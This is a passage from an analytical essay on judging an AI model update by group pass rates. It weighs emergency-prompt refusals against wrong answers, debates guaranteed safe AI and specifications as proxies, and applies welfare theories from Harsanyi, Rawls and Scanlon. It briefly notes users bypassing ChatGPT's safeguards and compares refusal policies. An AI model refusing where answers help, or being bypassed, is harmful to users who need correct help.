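Before the system could refuse, the overall pass rate was 92.1%. Now it is 97.5% on the prompts that the assistant answers, and at least 90% in every group. A group test that leaves out refusals would show a large improvement. But only 18% of people with an emergency now get a correct answer, down from 50%, and for the less common language the share has fallen from 70% to 45%.

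Refusing may still be the better policy for emergencies. The 160 refusals prevented 96 wrong answers and 64 correct ones. If correct answers do no harm, refusing is better on average for this group as long as a refusal does less than 60% (96/160) as much harm as a wrong answer. A refusal that gives the number for an ambulance probably meets this condition, but one that just ends the conversation may not. An evaluator should therefore report each group's pass rate on answered prompts, its refusal rate, and the share of all its prompts that get a correct answer.

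Real refusals can vary between groups of users too, as Haq and Saldías found for Black users who stated their identity. VALID's 15% rejection rate is an average over medical answers. It could well be higher for rare diseases, because a guide model trained on little text about a disease tends to give correct answers about it a low probability.

### The specification as a new proxy

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of powerful AI systems to rely much more on specifications. Their approach, guaranteed safe AI, has three parts: a mathematical model of the world that predicts the effects of the system's actions, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

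Dalrymple and colleagues mainly argue that testing can't rule out failures that the testers didn't find. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Testing also relies on future inputs resembling past ones. They compare the problem with civil engineering, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Better theory later helped bring the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

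In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, objects that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the world model matches the world. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest including the chance of error in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most e at each step, a proof covering n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − e)ⁿ. This lower bound falls as n grows, and with e at 0.1%, it is only 37% for a proof covering 1,000 steps.

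Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* notes that engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but this didn't cover the physical landing or a short circuit in the computer. By one analysis, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions. Misinformation is even harder to specify, because a genuine photograph can mislead people when someone presents it out of context.

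The specification can also become a target, just as an average score can. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measurable stand-in for harm may work well in ordinary situations but fail once a capable system optimizes for it. A proof can't correct this, because it applies only to the stand-in. A flawed specification can fail a whole group at once. If it limits a drug dose to the adult maximum, a verifier could certify an overdose for every infant.

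*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the position paper, argues that every approach to safety relies on assumptions, and that this one at least makes them explicit. That is an advantage, because a pediatrician could read the dose rule and notice the mistake, but nobody can read a learned cost model that way. The reply also argues that a world model can be useful without being exact. For instance, to prove that a machine won't overheat, engineers may need only a reliable upper limit on its temperature.

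But the two sides largely agree about chatbots. The reply concedes that the approach isn't promising for them, because natural language is so open-ended that specifying safety formally "seems intractable". It recommends the approach for areas that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and for software, where engineers have already verified seL4, the core of an operating system.

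Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds research on this approach, has also moved toward areas where specifications are easier to write. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, the program is shifting toward applications and will probably start with cybersecurity and microelectronics. In an interview on 28 November, ARIA (2025) said that the program needs results sooner because AI may soon change society, and that feedback comes much faster in information technology.

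## When gains to some can justify losses to others

Out of every 10,000 prompts, the new version of the assistant passes 450 more everyday prompts than the old one, but 80 fewer in the less common language and 80 fewer about medical emergencies. Tests can measure these changes but can't settle whether the gains justify the losses. Philosophers and economists have debated such trade-offs for decades, mostly about incomes and medical care.

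### Choosing without knowing who you will be

A well-known argument for judging by the average comes from Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*:

1. A moral judgment gives everyone's interests the same weight. To achieve this, the person judging imagines having an equal chance, 1/n, of being each of the n people involved.
2. A rational person who faces uncertainty picks the option with the highest expected utility.
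3. With equal chances, expected utility is (u₁ + u₂ + ... + uₙ)/n, which is everyone's average utility. The person therefore picks the option with the higher average.

Someone equally likely to have sent any of the 10,000 prompts has a 92.1% chance of getting a passing answer from the new version and an 89.2% chance from the old one. If all passing answers are equally valuable, that person should choose the new version.

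Harsanyi's ignorance is imaginary, but users' real situation is close to it if they all draw their prompts from the same distribution. Each user then has better prospects with the new version, and luck matters less as they send more prompts. If results are independent, someone who sends 100 prompts has about a 20% chance of getting fewer passing answers from the new version than from the old one. With 1,000 prompts, the chance is about 1%. As long as each failure is minor and reversible, nearly everyone eventually gains.

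### Where the premises fail

This distribution doesn't describe the prompts of someone who writes only in the less common language. Their pass rate falls from 0.80 to 0.70, so they can expect 100 fewer passing answers per 1,000 prompts. A net loss becomes more likely the more they use the assistant.

Mahtani (2017) argues in *The ex ante pareto principle* that a person's prospects can depend on how we pick out that person. The new version improves the prospects of "a random user" but worsens those of "the user who writes in the less common language", even if both descriptions refer to the same person. A developer who claims that an update improves each user's prospects therefore has to say what the users are assumed not to know about themselves.

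Emergencies can happen to anyone, so here people's prospects may be equal. But most people have few emergencies, and many good answers about recipes don't make up for one fatal answer. The pass rate counts all failures equally, whereas Harsanyi's argument is about utility. Suppose a failed emergency answer does K units of harm and any other failed answer does one. Per 10,000 prompts, the new version prevents 450 units of harm and causes 80 + 80K, so it does more harm than good if K is above about 4.6. If some of the failures are irreversible, K is probably much higher, in which case Harsanyi's rule favors the old version.

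Choosing K means comparing harms to different people. Harsanyi argues that everyone makes such comparisons, for instance when deciding which friend needs help most urgently. Making one requires imagining yourself in the other person's circumstances, with their tastes rather than your own.

### Judging by the worst position

John Rawls also asked what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains, each person has to care about every position in society because they could end up in any of them. But Rawls rejected probabilities that have no basis in evidence, and argued that people would use maximin, which picks the option whose worst outcome is best. If the outcomes are the groups' pass rates, maximin picks the old version, because its lowest rate is 0.80 and the new version's is 0.50. Group-robust training follows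 the same principle.

Harsanyi objects that maximin leads to absurd choices. A New Yorker offered an excellent job in Chicago would have to take a bad local job instead, because the plane to Chicago might crash. A doctor with one dose of antibiotic would have to use it to give a terminal cancer patient a few more months rather than cure an otherwise healthy person. In his view, anyone who uses maximin in effect treats the worst position as almost certain.

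That seems a strong objection when the developer knows that only 2% of prompts are emergencies. But Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagree about moral ideals, not technical points of decision theory. Rawls's model represents autonomy and reciprocity between people, while Harsanyi's represents an impersonal point of view, so better statistics about emergencies can't settle their disagreement.

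Lara Buchak defends a view between these two, which keeps the assumption of equal chances but gives extra weight to worse positions, much as a spectral risk measure does. *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* objects that this assumption is untenable.

### Does it matter who holds which score?

Maximin and the average have something in common: neither changes if two people swap scores. This property is called anonymity. Saposnik (1981), in *Rank-dominance in income distributions*, connects it to a rule known as the Suppes-Sen grading principle. Let x(i) be person i's income after a change and y(i) their income before it. The change is an improvement by this rule if there is some reassignment σ of the old incomes such that

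x(i) ≥ y(σ(i)) for every person i

In Saposnik's example, one person's income rises from 2 to 5 and another's falls from 4 to 3. The Pareto principle compares each person with themselves, so it doesn't count this as an improvement, because the second person loses. The grading principle counts it as an improvement because, if we swap the old incomes, the first person goes from 4 to 5 and the second from 2 to 3.

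Strassen's theorem implies that this condition is equivalent to first-order stochastic dominance for populations of equal size, because the reassignment pairs each new income with an old one that is no higher. The sizes must be equal because each new income is paired with exactly one old income.

Saposnik also proves that one income distribution dominates another exactly when every anonymous welfare measure that never falls as incomes rise ranks it at least as high. Anyone who accepts anonymity must therefore accept the earlier change, in which prompt A's cost rose from 0 to 0.9 and prompt B's fell from 1 to 0. Giving priority to the worst-off doesn't help the person who sent prompt A, because the change also lowered the highest cost from 1 to 0.9.

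However, anonymity doesn't settle the case of the assistant, because the verdict depends on whether the principle applies to single answers or to people's chances of getting a passing one. The new version's pass-or-fail results dominate the old version's, but its group pass rates don't, since the lowest falls from 0.80 to 0.50.

Francis points out in *Anonymity and Non-Identity Cases* that anonymity is not obviously true either. In Frances Kamm's counterexample, Ann and Bob are drowning and we can save only one of them. Saving Bob would also spare a third person a cold. Under the anonymous rule, we should save Bob, because one position improves and none gets worse. Kamm would toss a coin, because a cold is trivial next to Ann's life. Voorhoeve replies in *Should Losses Count* that if a chance of survival is valuable in itself, the coin toss improves the worst position and the anonymous rule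 no longer forbids it. Fish (2019) argues in *Against Anonymous Pareto* that the reasons that make the ordinary Pareto principle compelling count against the anonymous version.

### The same dispute over economic growth

Economists have two ways to measure who benefits from growth. An anonymous growth incidence curve compares the incomes at each rank before and after. A non-anonymous curve follows the people who started at each rank. Saposnik's two people show the difference:

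| Curve | Lower starting income | Higher starting income |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | 2 → 3 (+50%) | 4 → 5 (+25%) |
| Non-anonymous | 2 → 5 (+150%) | 4 → 3 (−25%) |

*Non-anonymous growth incidence curves, Income mobility and social welfare dominance* (Bourguignon, 2011) defends the second kind by arguing that the "status quo matters", so welfare should depend on where people started as well as where they ended up.

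Following individuals can also make a change look better. Berman and Bourguignon (2023), in *On the social welfare interpretation of growth incidence curves*, studied US full-time workers who were 30 to 40 years old in 1980. Over the next decade, earnings grew faster at the higher ranks, but people who started near the bottom generally gained more than those who started near the top. The non-anonymous curve, which follows individuals, indicated a clear rise in welfare, while the anonymous curve, which compares ranks, indicated the opposite. They warn that the non-anonymous curve may give too much weight to mobility.

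Plotting score changes against old scores can also mislead a developer. Some prompts had low old scores only through bad luck, and their scores will rise even if the model is no better. Each point on the curve averages the changes for all prompts that started with the same score, so it can hide losses on some of them.

### Separate people and their complaints

Going to the dentist is unpleasant but worthwhile because it spares the same person worse pain later. *The Separateness of Persons Objection* explains that utilitarians extend this reasoning across people, accepting harm to some if it prevents greater harm to others. Rawls objected that this treats society as if it were one person. A user who sends every kind of prompt gets better everyday answers in return for worse emergency ones, but someone who writes only in the less common language gets worse answers and no benefit in return.

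Robert Nozick similarly objected that using one person for another's benefit fails to respect the first as a separate person. *Sacrifice and separate persons* (2005) quotes R. M. Hare's reply that equal concern for people simply means giving their interests equal weight. Harsanyi adds that denying someone a resource because others need it more isn't using that person. But this assumes that the person had no prior right to the resource, and users who have come to rely on the old version might say they have some claim to it.

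T. M. Scanlon's contractualism turns the objection into a test of whether an act is wrong. An act is wrong if any principle that permits it is one that someone could reasonably reject, and Scanlon lets people object only on behalf of single individuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a choice between letting an innocent person suffer electric shocks and interrupting a televised match. No single viewer's complaint about the interruption is as strong as that person's complaint about the shocks, however many millions are watching.

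Voorhoeve examines a precise version, in which a person's complaint is larger if they lose more or start worse off. In one illustration, the complaint is the drop in the square root of the person's well-being. If we use pass rates as a crude measure of well-being, the emergency group's complaint against the new version is √0.9 − √0.5 = 0.24, and the everyday group's complaint against the old version is √0.95 − √0.9 = 0.03. The emergency group's complaint is larger, so the developer should keep the old version, even though the everyday group is 45 times as big.

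This result assumes that people's complaints are about their group's pass rate. Contractualists disagree about whether complaints concern prospects or outcomes. Steuwer finds that framing unhelpful, and Suikkanen counts both. If everyone is equally likely to have an emergency, and K is low enough for the new version to improve everyone's prospects, nobody can complain about their prospects. If only outcomes count, both versions leave someone with a failed emergency answer and an equally strong complaint. Comparing single complaints then gives no reason to prefer 20 such failures to 100, which is hard to accept.

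In Voorhoeve's own objection, 900 people on an island have a disease that gets steadily worse until treatment. The doctor can take one of two routes. On the first, patient 1 waits 1 day, patient 2 waits 2 days, and so on up to patient 900, who waits 900 days. On the second, patient 900 waits only 2 days, but everyone else waits 2 days longer than on the first. Patient 900 has by far the largest complaint, since that patient would wait 898 days longer on the first route, so under the complaint model the doctor should take the second. But the waits then range from 2 to 901 days instead of 1 to 900, so the wait at every rank is one day longer. Minimizing the largest individual loss can therefore produce a distribution that is worse under first-order dominance.

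Voorhoeve concludes that nobody has a claim to a particular place in a queue ordered by luck. That argument fits a first release better than an update, because Voorhoeve assumes neither option is the status quo.

### Priority, leveling down and bans on regressions

Prioritarians allow gains to offset losses but give more weight to people who are worse off. A mild form of this priority averages the square roots of the pass rates and still favors the new version, which scores 0.958 against 0.944 for the old one. A much stronger form, which values a pass rate p at −1/p³, favors the old version, with an average of −1.42 against −1.44 for the new one. In *Consequentialism and the separateness of persons*, Fischer (2024) complains that many readings of the separateness objection target parts of consequentialism that its defenders can amend in this way.

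A rule that limits only the gap between groups has a worse problem, because making everyone equally badly off would satisfy it. A version that passed half of the prompts in every group would have no gap, while the old version has a gap of ten points. Philosophers call this the leveling-down objection. Priority avoids it by counting any drop in anyone's score as a loss. Maximin doesn't require leveling down, but it can rank a leveled-down version equal to the original, because it ignores losses outside the worst group. Rawls's lexical version avoids this by comparing the second-worst positions when the worst are tied, then the third-worst, and so on.

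A ban on any update that makes any prompt worse would block almost all progress. It would have stopped every upgrade Xu and Wu studied, because all nine of their comparisons between GPT models contained reliable regressions. The ban's effect would also depend on which version came first. If the developer had released the new version before the old one, the ban would forbid switching to the old one because everyday prompts would get worse, and emergency users would be left with a pass rate of 0.50.

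### Weighting test items by welfare

A less drastic option is to keep the average but give important prompts more weight. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, work out how to do this when AI labs respond to the benchmark. The benchmark's designer chooses a weight for each item, and the lab puts its effort where the weighted score rises most cheaply. For a single item, the best weight is

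v = w × x / (x + r × s)

Here w is the item's value to society, x is how easily the lab can improve it, s is the variance of the results, and r is the lab's aversion to risk. If r × s equals 4x, the item gets a weight of only w/5, because noisy results discourage investment. This reduction makes sense for steering research, but not for deciding on a release, because a failed emergency answer matters just as much when the results are noisy.

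Haupt and colleagues estimated w from a survey of 1,500 workers about which tasks they wanted AI to take over or help with. They compared 317 items from common benchmarks on these two measures. Eight items were on the frontier, meaning no other item was at least as good on both measures and better on one. None of the 52 mathematics items was on the frontier.

The choice of whose welfare to count matters a great deal. Haupt and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out consumers, students and safety, so it might give little weight to a patient's question about chest pain. They also used a language model to link items to work activities and small models to estimate costs and noise, and they don't compute a final set of weights.

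With any positive weights, enough small gains can still offset a severe loss. Bao and colleagues therefore recommend hard or lexicographic constraints for high-stakes cases. A lexicographic rule compares safety first and considers helpfulness only to break ties. Harsanyi's objection to absolute priority applies to this rule, because a tiny gain in safety would justify any loss of helpfulness. A fixed minimum, such as a pass rate of 0.85 on emergencies, is less extreme because the developer can still make trade-offs above that level.

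### What each rule implies for the assistant

| Rule | Old version | New version | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average pass rate | 0.892 | 0.921 | New |
| Least harm per 10,000 prompts, if K = 10 | 1,260 | 1,690 | Old |
| Priority, with square roots | 0.944 | 0.958 | New |
| Maximin over groups | 0.80 | 0.50 | Old |
| Smallest maximum complaint, by group | 0.03 | 0.24 | Old |
| No group gets worse | | Two groups get worse | Old |

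The developer may be able to use both versions, sending everyday prompts to the new one and all other prompts to the old one. The pass rates would then be 0.95, 0.80 and 0.90, for an average of 0.937, which is higher than either version achieves alone. No group would be worse off than under the old version, and no rule in the table would rank either version above this combination.

This requires the system to recognize the groups. A program can usually detect a language, but emergencies are harder to detect. If the system recognized 90% of emergencies and sent the rest to the new version, the pass rate on emergencies would be 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.86. The developer would then have to justify a loss of four percentage points on emergencies instead of forty.
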